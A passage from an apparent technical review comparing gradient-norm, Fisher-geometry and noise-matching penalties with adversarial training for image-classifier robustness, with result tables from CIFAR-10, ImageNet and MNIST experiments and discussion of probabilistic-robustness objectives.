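| Equal in all directions | diag(1, 1) | 0.0144 |
| Only the first input | diag(2, 0) | 0.0044 |
| Only the second input | diag(0, 2) | 0.36 |

Penalising all directions equally is a sensible default when the perturbations are unknown, because it covers all of them. Rajput shows that in this model it always gives lower drift than no penalty. But here it divides every weight by five and leaves the direction of v unchanged, so a classifier that uses the sign of the output (with no bias) makes the same errors as before. Lower drift improves decisions only if the penalty changes the relative weights of the classifier's inputs, as it did in the earlier two-class example.

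The theorem also does not cover attackers, because it assumes that perturbations are independent of the input, whereas an attacker chooses a different direction for each image after seeing the trained network. A penalty on all directions reduces sensitivity in the attacker's direction, but the average drift does not directly bound the damage from the worst perturbation.

Rajput's experiment with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 shows this difference. The matched penalty uses an estimate of Σ_task as Σ′.

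| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched penalty | 81.0% | 73.8% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 64.7% | 62.2% | 44.6% |

Without either method, accuracy was 78.0% on clean images and 50.2% on noisy ones. The penalty improved accuracy by almost 24 points on noisy images and slightly on clean ones. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images by 12 points and greatly reduced it on clean ones, but it performed far better under attack.

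## How do penalties and adversarial training compare in experiments?

Adversarial training does better than penalties in most published comparisons, but the size of its advantage depends on which quantity is penalised and on the network's activation function. On ImageNet, training with a penalty on the loss gradient reached 51.58% robust accuracy in less than two thirds of the time that adversarial training took to reach 56.12%. Penalties on the output's Jacobian or Fisher information have done much worse under strong attacks.

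### The case against gradient penalties

For years, researchers regarded gradient penalties as a much weaker defence than adversarial training. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) noted that results had been mixed and that no gradient penalty had matched multi-step adversarial training. Researchers had also become sceptical of the approach because several defences that aimed for small gradients turned out to rely on gradient masking. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) cites seven earlier papers whose results were inconclusive or poor on large datasets.

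Finlay and Oberman argued that a gradient penalty could compete. Let m be the correct class's lead over the runner-up in the network's output, and let g be the dual norm of the lead's gradient. Let ω be the most by which the lead can fall below its linear approximation within a distance ε. No perturbation of size ε can cause an error if

(m − ω) / g ≥ ε.

For example, with m = 0.6, ω = 0.1 and g = 10, the prediction is safe up to ε = 0.05. A small gradient is not enough by itself, because a network can reduce g while reducing m or increasing ω. Finlay and Oberman could only estimate ω by sampling, so their bound is not a certificate.

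Their penalty is the squared dual norm of the loss gradient. To avoid differentiating a derivative, they take a small step along the gradient, divide the change in the loss by the length of the step, and penalise the square of the result. On CIFAR-10 networks this ran about 50% faster than the exact calculation. They then attacked 1,000 test images with four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation of each image.

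| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
| Seven-step PGD at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points. At 8/255, however, the penalised network is 12.7 points less accurate under attack than the network adversarially trained for that budget, although its clean accuracy is seven points higher. Their most robust penalised network tolerated slightly larger ℓ2 perturbations than the adversarially trained one (0.81 against 0.74 on average), but the adversarially trained network had been trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

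The ImageNet results were weak. Even when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five, accuracy was 47.21% for perturbations of size 2/255 and 4.07% for perturbations of size 8/255. There was no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one would have taken too long.

### A gradient-norm penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a similar penalty on a Swin transformer, a modern image network. With ε = 4/255 and pixel values between 0 and 1, they minimised

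0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · ε‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₁.

This objective is the first-order approximation of the min-max objective for an ℓ∞ budget, except that the penalty's weight relative to the clean loss is 1.5 times as large. It is computed only on clean images, so the experiment tests whether training needs a search for the worst perturbation. The experiment provides little evidence about Fisher penalties on features, because its penalty constrains the loss and not the features.

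Both methods started from the same kind of pretrained network and ran for 100 epochs. The adversarial training used three-step PGD and followed the best ImageNet recipe at the time. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
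| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty took 63% as much time per batch as adversarial training. Adversarial training's lead in robust accuracy grew from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 at the largest. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that it might lead by more at the small budgets if it had also trained on them. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below ten points at every budget up to 32/255. Giving the penalty more weight raised its robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

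Results were similar on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images, while adversarial training gave 42.05% and 69.81%. This adversarial baseline looks weak, especially on clean images, where Robey and colleagues' ResNet of the same depth, trained with ten-step PGD, was about 14 points more accurate. The penalty's clean-accuracy advantage may therefore disappear against a better-tuned baseline.

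### Smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the earlier failure to the ReLU activation function. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. Earlier researchers had suggested that the jump in slope might be a problem but had not measured its effect.

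Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a pretrained ResNet-50. This reduced accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned each version for three epochs, then trained it for 50 more with either the penalty or three-step PGD. They tested all six networks on ImageNet using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
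|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by only one point with adversarial training. A single unit, a · ReLU(wx + b), illustrates why. Its slope with respect to x is aw when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A small change in b moves where the unit switches on, but usually leaves the slope at a given training image unchanged. The derivative of the penalty with respect to b is then zero, so the penalty can't guide where the unit switches on. With GELU, the slope at the image changes smoothly with b.

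Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks also used ReLU, but their penalty still produced some robustness, possibly because they measured the change in the loss over a short step, which can include the effect of a unit switching on during that step. They also used a different form of the penalty, so the two experiments do not isolate the effect of measuring over a step.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also report that, even with smooth activations, training could collapse unless they used an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, and a very low initial learning rate. The gradient's size changes drastically early in training, which may have contributed to the disappointing results of earlier work.

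The ResNet-50 results suggest that a smooth activation matters more here than the transformer design. Transformers do not necessarily have steadier gradients than convolutional networks. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, the average input-gradient norm on CIFAR-10 varied more between batches for a vision transformer (0.345) than for DenseNet-121 (0.268) or ResNet-18 (0.247).

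*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) examines a more specific property, the fastest rate at which an activation's slope changes. This rate is about 0.80 for GELU and 0.50 for SiLU, while ReLU has no finite value. In the table above, SiLU's robust accuracy is less than one point higher than GELU's, which is weak evidence that the rate is the cause.

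### Checks for gradient masking

A penalty that shrinks gradients could simply make attacks fail, as the rescaled logits in the previous section did. AutoAttack guards against this to some extent, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further checks on the penalised Swin transformer:

- Adding two more attacks to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points.
- Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks lowered it by 0.02 points.
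- Perturbations built on the adversarially trained network were less harmful than direct ones. Accuracy was 63.59% under the transferred perturbations and 54% under the same PGD attack aimed at the penalised network itself.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew.

When a network masks its gradients, perturbations from another network often do more damage than direct attacks. Here they did less damage, and extra attacks had little effect, so masking is unlikely to explain much of the 51.58%.

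The penalty also avoided the catastrophic overfitting that affects one-step adversarial training. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same transformer with random-start FGSM, its robustness collapsed partway through training. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

### Why adversarial training still leads

At the clean images, the two robust transformers have almost the same loss gradient size and curvature. The average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient is 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 after standard training. The largest curvature of the loss surface averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million after standard training.

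The penalised and adversarially trained networks differ away from the clean images. Along the direction of a PGD attack, the gradient and curvature grow faster in the penalised network, and its loss ends up higher and is less linear across the perturbation budget. The penalty controls only the slope at each training image, not the width of the flat region around it, whereas adversarial training also evaluates the loss farther from the image. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for one epoch with the gradient penalty applied at attacked images, robust accuracy was 56.49%, slightly higher than with adversarial training alone.

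The direction of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. In both robust networks, the input gradient is largest near edges in the image, while in the standard network it is largest in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, without explicitly penalizing their size. Its accuracy was 35.02% under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. Training may have shrunk the gradients indirectly, so this result does not prove that alignment alone causes the robustness.

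### Partial isometry

Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, designed a penalty around the eigenvalues of the output Fisher matrix F. They start from the Fisher–Rao distance between two output distributions p and q,

d(p, q) = 2 arccos( Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ) ),

which Picot and colleagues also use in their training objective. Its square is approximately δᵀFδ for a small perturbation δ. Let r be the distance from the network's current output to the nearest distribution that favours another class. Within this approximation, no perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes the prediction if λ_max(F) is at most r²/ε².

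Robustness requires only the upper limit, but the penalty pushes all of the K − 1 eigenvalues that can be non-zero towards r²/ε², raising small eigenvalues as well as lowering large ones. The output then changes at the same rate in each of the K − 1 corresponding directions and does not respond to the rest, which makes the network a "partial isometry". Shi-Garrier and colleagues found that this stricter condition worked better. It also prevents the network from minimising the penalty by becoming so confident that F shrinks to zero, which is possible with a Fisher penalty on the output.

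Finding r exactly is awkward, so the target uses the distance to the uniform distribution instead, which is at least as large. For a ten-class network that is certain of its answer, this distance is 2.50, while the distance to an even split between two classes is 1.57. Because the target depends on the square of the distance, it allows about 2.5 times as much sensitivity in this case as the robustness condition does. Even a network that meets the target exactly may therefore fail the robustness condition.

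The paper compared the penalty with ten-step PGD training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on MNIST. Under a 40-step PGD attack, accuracy fell to 50% at a budget of 0.325 for the adversarially trained network and 0.4 for the penalised one. The paper concludes that the penalty is more robust to large perturbations, but the test is weak. The attack used steps of size 0.01, so 40 of them could move a pixel by at most 0.4 from its starting point, which leaves little room to search at the largest budgets. The adversarially trained network was also trained only on perturbations up to 0.2. Finally, the test counted only images that each network already classified correctly, which excluded more images for the penalised network (94.0% clean accuracy) than for the adversarially trained one (98.8%).

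AutoAttack gives a very different result. The table in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* lists the budgets as 0.15 in ℓ2 and 1.5 in ℓ∞, but these are almost certainly swapped, because an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5 would let an attacker turn any MNIST image into any other. With the budgets corrected, the results are:

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2, 1.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 0.15 |
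|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.01% | 35.70% | 10.38% |
| Shen's penalty | 98.84% | 1.68% | 0.03% |
| Jacobian penalty on the output | 98.95% | 38.74% | 13.30% |
| Partial isometry | 96.51% | 43.38% | 22.15% |
| Adversarial training | 98.98% | 73.34% | 95.43% |

Partial isometry is the best of the penalties, but adversarial training does far better, even against ℓ2 attacks that it did not train on. Shen's penalty does worse than no defence, which is less surprising given that it contains no derivative with respect to the input. Although the table labels Shen's penalty "Fisher information regularization", its result is not evidence about the feature-level Fisher penalty of Pensia and colleagues, whose MNIST tests used only weak attacks.

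The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because Shi-Garrier and colleagues built PGD perturbations on a separate, undefended DenseNet-121 and transferred them to the defended networks. Transferred attacks can greatly overstate robustness, and in the ImageNet test above they gave accuracy more than nine points higher than direct PGD. At 8/255, accuracy was 39.68% with partial isometry and 66.61% with adversarial training, compared with 4.05% for Shen's penalty and 3.66% for the Jacobian penalty. The adversarial training figure may also be inflated because the training used one-step FGSM, which is prone to collapse under stronger attacks. The partial-isometry penalty reduced clean accuracy from 92.93% to 76.86%.

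Its training took almost six times as long as standard training on MNIST, but less time than ten-step adversarial training. *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* describes a related penalty for failing to preserve distances. On CIFAR-10, robustness to FGSM improved as the penalty's weight grew. Clean accuracy rose from 84.79% to 86.75% at a small weight, then fell to 79.28% and finally to 25.42% at the largest weight. FGSM is too weak an attack to establish how robust these networks are.

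### A lower limit on feature sensitivity

The comparisons so far measure a network's predictions. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, studies what training does to the features, starting with a theorem about standard training. Suppose the label is

y = a·s + ρ b·n + noise,

where s is a signal, n is a nuisance, and a and b are vectors of length 1. The entries of s and n are independent standard Gaussian variables. The nuisance might be a scanner artefact that helps predict a diagnosis in the training hospital but not elsewhere. An encoder maps (s, n) to features, and a decoder maps the features to a prediction that changes by at most L per unit change in the features. Rajput proves that if the two together minimise the expected squared error, the encoder's Jacobian J must satisfy

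E‖J‖²_F ≥ ρ²/L².

The best prediction is a·s + ρ b·n, which has slope ρ along b. The decoder can contribute a factor of at most L to this slope, so the encoder must contribute at least ρ/L. Small Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each input therefore moves the features by an average squared distance, or "drift", of at least about σ²ρ²/L². If ρ = 0.5 and L = 1, the encoder's squared Jacobian norm must be at least 0.25. Ignoring the nuisance would raise the squared error by ρ², also 0.25, so standard training favors encoders that use it.

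The proof covers only this linear-Gaussian model with squared error. Rajput offers a qualitative extension to other losses but no numerical bound for deep networks. On a trained transformer, the theoretical limit was 100 to 1,000 times too low. The same argument gives a lower limit for the useful signal s, since any predictor must be sensitive to what it uses. As Rajput acknowledges, whether n counts as a nuisance depends on how people later use the network, not on the theorem.

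### What each method does to the features

Rajput then trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in several ways. One used the noise-matching penalty with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, plus the classification loss on the noisy copies. A control kept the noisy copies but dropped the matching term. The worst-case methods were PGD training, with 20 steps and perturbations of up to 4/255, and virtual adversarial training.

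The main measure is Rajput's own class-spread score, which is the average distance between feature vectors in the same class divided by the average distance between class centres. Lower values mean tighter classes relative to their separation. Rajput also trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the features of the last transformer block. The noise in the table has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Training | Jacobian norm | Score, clean | Score, with noise | Probe accuracy, clean | Probe accuracy, with noise | Share kept |
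|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.58 | 1.093 | 1.584 | 68.2% | 52.4% | 77% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.01 | 1.276 | 1.524 | 78.8% | 67.6% | 86% |
| Noisy copies only | 13.09 | 1.074 | 1.262 | 78.7% | 73.7% | 94% |
| Noise matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.050 | 79.6% | 72.9% | 92% |
| PGD | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.461 | 67.3% | 63.8% | 95% |

PGD training reduced the Jacobian norm by 91%, more than any other method, but had the worst score on clean images. Rajput attributes this to PGD suppressing sensitivity along the attack direction while the remaining sensitivity concentrates in other directions. However, the Jacobian norm covers all directions, and it still fell. The remaining sensitivity may be concentrated in fewer directions, but Rajput did not measure this directly. The norm also depends on the scale of the features. Rajput found that the decoder was equally sensitive after standard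 training and noise matching, but did not report this check for PGD, so smaller features could account for part of the drop.

The score is a ratio, so it can change without the classes becoming tighter or looser. When Rajput fine-tuned an ImageNet transformer with noise matching, the score improved from 1.230 to 0.936 even though distances within classes grew by 64%, so the class centres must have moved to about 2.2 times as far apart. A better score also doesn't guarantee more useful features. Virtual adversarial training has a worse clean score than standard training, but its probe accuracy is more than ten points higher.

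The ranking also depends on the noise level. PGD scores worse than standard training on clean images but better at a noise level of 0.1. The PGD features keep the largest share of their probe accuracy under this noise, but they have the lowest accuracy on clean images, and their noisy accuracy is still nine points below noise matching. Most of the improvement in probe accuracy seems to come from training on noisy copies, because the matching term adds less than one point on clean images and slightly lowers accuracy on noisy ones, though it does improve the score. The PGD score and Jacobian norm are averages over three runs, but all other results in the table come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

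A separate ResNet-18 experiment shows more clearly that stable predictions do not require stable features. With noise of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial training, which applies a worst-case criterion to the output, raised accuracy from 40.04% to 65.17%, but the features drifted about as far as after standard training (0.699 against 0.692). A comparison based only on features would have missed this improvement. Noise matching cut the drift to 0.385 and reached 80.38% accuracy.

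Neither experiment shows which method resists attacks better. For the small transformer, Rajput reports accuracy only under one-step FGSM and gives no figure for the PGD-trained network. At 4/255, standard training scored 44.50% and noise matching 45.30%. The standard network's accuracy barely changed between 1/255 and 4/255, which suggests that the one-step attack failed to find stronger perturbations. In *The Matching Principle*, where Rajput did use PGD, adversarial training was far more robust than the matched penalty.

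### Which results are comparable

The table below lists the main results. Only rows with the same letter are directly comparable, because they share a dataset, network, budget and attack. No row compares the feature-level Fisher penalty with adversarial training under a strong attack.

| Group | Method | Penalised quantity | Attack | Robust accuracy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ImageNet, Swin (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Gradient-norm penalty | ℓ1 norm of loss gradient | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 51.58% | 1.85 s per batch |
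| A | Adversarial training | Loss on attacked images | Same | 56.12% | 2.94 s per batch |
| B: ImageNet, ResNet-50 with GELU (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Gradient-norm penalty | ℓ1 norm of loss gradient | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30.00% | Not reported |
| B | Adversarial training | Loss on attacked images | Same | 32.64% | Not reported |
| C: CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34 (Finlay and Oberman) | Gradient penalty | Squared ℓ1 norm of loss gradient | Best of four attacks, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41.31% | 5.2 hours |
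| C | Adversarial training | Loss on attacked images | Same | 53.98% | 12.1 hours |
| D: MNIST, small network (Shi-Garrier and colleagues) | Partial isometry | Distance of Fisher eigenvalues from a target | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 0.15 | 22.15% | About 6 × standard |
| D | Adversarial training | Loss on attacked images | Same | 95.43% | More than partial isometry |
| E: CIFAR-10, small transformer (Rajput) | Noise matching | Feature change under noise | FGSM, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 45.30% | About 1.3 × standard |
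| E | Standard training | None | Same | 44.50% | 1 × |

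## Are there useful objectives between the two, or combining them?

Several objectives lie between noise training and min-max adversarial training. They help when perturbations arise by chance but protect poorly against an attacker, who can choose a perturbation that random noise would almost never produce. Other methods still search for a harmful perturbation and change only what they penalise. These resist attacks better, and one, FIRE, slightly outperforms TRADES.

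### Three ways to interpolate

Take the losses ℓ(f(x + δ), y) of one example, with δ drawn from a stated distribution. The intermediate objectives combine these losses into a single score in different ways. Rice and colleagues use the Lq norm of the loss,

( E_δ[ ℓ^q ] )^(1/q),

which is the average loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. This norm is separate from the one that measures the size of δ. A tilted loss uses an exponential instead:

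(1/t) log E_δ[ exp(tℓ) ]

The exponentially tilted loss approaches the average loss over perturbations as t goes to zero and the maximum as t grows. Training weights each perturbation's gradient in proportion to exp(tℓ), where ℓ is the loss at that perturbation. At t = 1, a perturbation with a loss of 3 gets about 18 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1.

Probabilistically robust learning ignores a fraction ρ of the perturbations. With the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, Robey and colleagues minimise

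P_(x,y)[ P_δ( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) > ρ ],

the share of examples on which more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations cause an error. For other losses, an example's score is the smallest number that at most a fraction ρ of its losses exceed. Finance calls this the value at risk. It is hard to optimise, so Robey and colleagues train on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ρ. CVaR is never lower than the value at risk.

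Suppose 100 perturbations of an image are equally likely and one causes an error. The cross-entropy loss is 3 for that perturbation and 0.1 for each of the others.

| Objective | Score with 0-1 loss | Score with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Lq norm, q = 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Lq norm, q = 10 | 0.63 | 1.89 |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Tilted, t = 10 | 0.54 | 2.54 |
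| Value at risk, ρ = 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Value at risk, ρ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.01 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum | 1 | 3 |

The error affects CVaR at both settings but does not affect the value at risk at either. At ρ = 0.01, CVaR equals the maximum. Robey and colleagues prefer ρ to q and t because it is directly the share of perturbations that may fail.

### The Lq norm in many dimensions

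When q is large, a few perturbations with high losses dominate the Lq norm, and random sampling rarely finds them. Rice and colleagues therefore draw perturbations with probability proportional to ℓ^t times their original density, raising t from 0 to q. They then estimate the norm by taking the geometric mean of the losses. This works because the derivative of log E[ℓ^t] with respect to t is the average of log ℓ over the perturbations drawn at that t. Their sampler follows the loss gradient with some added randomness, so at large q it resembles a noisy attack.

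They estimated the losses of three CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The noise-trained network has the lowest loss up to q = 10, and the PGD-trained network has the lowest loss from q = 100 upward. Testing at only one extreme would not show this crossover.

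Even at q = 1,000, the standard network's estimated loss is far below the loss that PGD finds. The sampler may have missed harmful perturbations, but the true norm could also be this low. A box half as wide as the budget in each of the 3,072 coordinates fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the budget's volume. If the loss were 18 throughout that box and negligible elsewhere, the norm at q = 1,000 would be only about 2. The box would have little effect on a tilted loss until t reached about 118, and Robey and colleagues report that the tilted loss's gradients become unstable at large t.

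The gap is much smaller with fewer dimensions. Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, which need only a few parameters. For the standard network, the estimate at q = 1,000 was 4.889, close to the worst loss the sampler found, 5.625.

Training on the Lq norm gives partial protection. On MNIST, the loss under PGD was 7.363 after noise training, 1.646 after training at q = 1,000 with the new sampler, and 0.270 after 50-step PGD training. The sampler also used 50 gradient steps per example, so it gave less protection than PGD training for about the same computation. Rice and colleagues found training on CIFAR-10 difficult because a good estimate of the norm needs so many samples.

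### Training for probabilistic robustness

CVaR is easier to train on because it has a simple form:

CVaR = minimum over α of α + E_δ[ max(ℓ − α, 0) ] / ρ

In the example with 100 perturbations and ρ = 0.05, the best α is 0.1, which gives 0.1 + 0.01 × 2.9 / 0.05 = 0.68. The algorithm of Robey and colleagues processes each batch as follows:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
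2. Raise the image's threshold α if more than a fraction ρ of these losses reach it, and lower α if fewer do.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Update the weights to reduce the amount by which losses exceed α. Losses below α have no effect.

The algorithm needs no input gradient, and at ρ = 1 it becomes ordinary noise training. Robey and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise and attacks of up to 8/255. The table's last column gives the share of images the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations. DALE is another form of adversarial training.

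| Training | Clean | Noisy | PGD attack | Correct on 99% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 89.95% | 8.93% | 76.46% |
| Lq norm | 85.07% | 84.41% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 84.69% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

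Probabilistically robust training is the best choice here for random noise. It loses almost no accuracy when noise is added and beats the best alternative in the last column by 5.65 points, but it gives no protection against PGD. The noise-training baseline looks weak, since it should beat standard training on the kind of noise it was trained on.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the method did better under PGD, with 26.03% accuracy, but PGD training reached 94.45%. Robey and colleagues also show that lowering ρ raises accuracy under attack but reduces clean accuracy.

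One of their theorems helps explain the poor result under attack. The theorem covers two Gaussian classes with equal variance in every direction, and perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best clean error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the input dimension d grows, but at ρ = 0 the gap does not shrink.

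The gap shrinks because the requirement is weaker. The best linear classifier is optimized for a shift of length v, where a fraction ρ of the ball lies further than v from the centre in a given direction. An attacker can shift by the full ε in the harmful direction, but with 3,072 inputs, v is only about 4% of ε at ρ = 0.01 and about 9% at ρ = 10⁻⁶. For v to reach half of ε, ρ would have to be below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, and no practical number of random draws could test for such a rare event.

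### Misclassified images with zero loss

The 0-1 objective can also give a score of zero to an image that the network misclassifies. At ρ = 0.05, this happens if the one harmful perturbation in 100 is δ = 0, which is the image itself. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by taking the larger of the clean loss and the probabilistic loss for each example. The corrected objective equals the clean error plus the share of examples that the classifier gets right when unperturbed but on which more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations cause errors. This resembles the split into natural and boundary error behind TRADES.

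The correction also makes the objective interpolate between worst-case and standard training, as intended. Without the correction, no value of ρ gives standard training. Let P be the fraction of perturbations that cause an error on an example. Bungert and colleagues replace the jump at P = ρ with min(P/ρ, 1), which rises gradually and equals the CVaR of the 0-1 loss. The lowest achievable value of the corrected objective approaches that of worst-case training as ρ goes to zero, and that of standard training as ρ grows without limit. When ρ exceeds 1, it is no longer a fraction and only reduces the weight of the noise term.

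These results describe the best possible classifier when P is known exactly. In practice, training estimates P from random draws, so even a very small ρ does not protect against perturbations that the draws miss.

### What a learner can guarantee

Learning theory gives another reason to relax the worst case. A learning method is proper if it must output a classifier from the class it was given. For example, if the class consists of all linear classifiers, a proper method must return a single linear classifier, not a majority vote of several. Training the weights of a fixed network architecture is proper.

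The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class of classifiers as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ordinary classification, if the VC dimension is finite, the classifier with the lowest training error is close to the best in the class once there are enough examples. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for some classes with finite VC dimension, no proper method (one that always picks a classifier from the class) can guarantee a low worst-case error, however many training examples it has.

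Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that ignoring a fraction ρ of the perturbations does not remove this obstacle. In their construction, the perturbation budgets around m images do not overlap. For every subset of these images, the class contains a classifier that errs in a tiny patch near each image in the subset. Different classifiers have different patches, so the VC dimension is at most 1. Yet a classifier's robustness on the other images cannot be inferred from its robustness on the training images.

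The proof extends to any ρ below 1 by adding a patch around each image where every classifier errs, which fills exactly a fraction ρ of the image's budget. If a classifier also errs on a patch of its own, however small, the total exceeds ρ and its loss changes from 0 to 1. For any proper method, there is a data distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero error, but the method's output has error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

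Raman and colleagues prove that several changes remove the obstacle for every class with finite VC dimension:

- Replace the jump with a loss that changes gradually with P, such as min(P/ρ, 1). The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ρ², so halving ρ takes about four times as many.
- Train at a stricter level ρ\* but measure the error at ρ, and compare it with the best error in the class at ρ\*. The number of examples grows roughly as 1/(ρ − ρ\*)².
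- Minimise the exact worst-case loss on the training set, but measure the result at some ρ above zero. The error is then close to the best worst-case error in the class, for any fixed distribution of perturbations.

All three allow some rare failures, so none guarantees robustness against an attacker. Raman and colleagues also study a relaxation that keeps the worst case but measures it over a smaller set of perturbations than the one used in training. This relaxation works under extra conditions, which they verify for linear classifiers.

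CVaR therefore has a theoretical advantage as well as a computational one, although the theorem covers CVaR with the 0-1 loss, not with the cross-entropy loss that Robey and colleagues use. The negative results rely on specially constructed classes, so they do not show that neural networks on images face the same obstacle.

### FIRE

Fisher geometry does not have to be average-case. FIRE, the method of Picot and colleagues, searches for the perturbation that moves the output distribution furthest, as measured by the same Fisher–Rao distance d that partial isometry uses, then penalises the square of that distance:

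E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + β · maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of d(p(x), p(x + δ))² ]

For a small ℓ2 budget ε, FIRE's penalty is approximately βε²λ_max(F), so it depends on the largest eigenvalue of F rather than the trace. FIRE is designed to lose little protection against rare harmful perturbations, but like TRADES, it relies on PGD to find them.

For small changes, d² is about twice the KL divergence, so FIRE and TRADES differ mainly in their weights. They behave differently for large changes, because d² cannot exceed π², or about 9.9, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. If an attack lowers the probability of one of two classes from 0.999 to 0.001, d² is 9.1 and the KL divergence is 6.9. If the probability instead falls from 0.999999 to 0.000001, d² rises only to 9.8 but the KL divergence doubles to 13.8. FIRE therefore limits how much one badly misclassified image can dominate training.

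Picot and colleagues also compare the methods on a linear classifier with two Gaussian classes. They look for Pareto-optimal solutions, which no other solution beats on both clean and robust accuracy. As they varied the penalty's weight, FIRE's solutions covered all the Pareto-optimal points, while TRADES's missed a segment. They say in the introduction that they prove this, but their evidence is a numerical run on one two-dimensional example.

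The example is also unusual because an attacker can move one class's centre past the other's. The attack has length 0.1, while each class mean is only 0.048 from the origin. The most robust classifier in the comparison has 30.9% robust accuracy, below the 50% that always giving the same answer would score.

The tests on images are more informative. The table gives averages over five runs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

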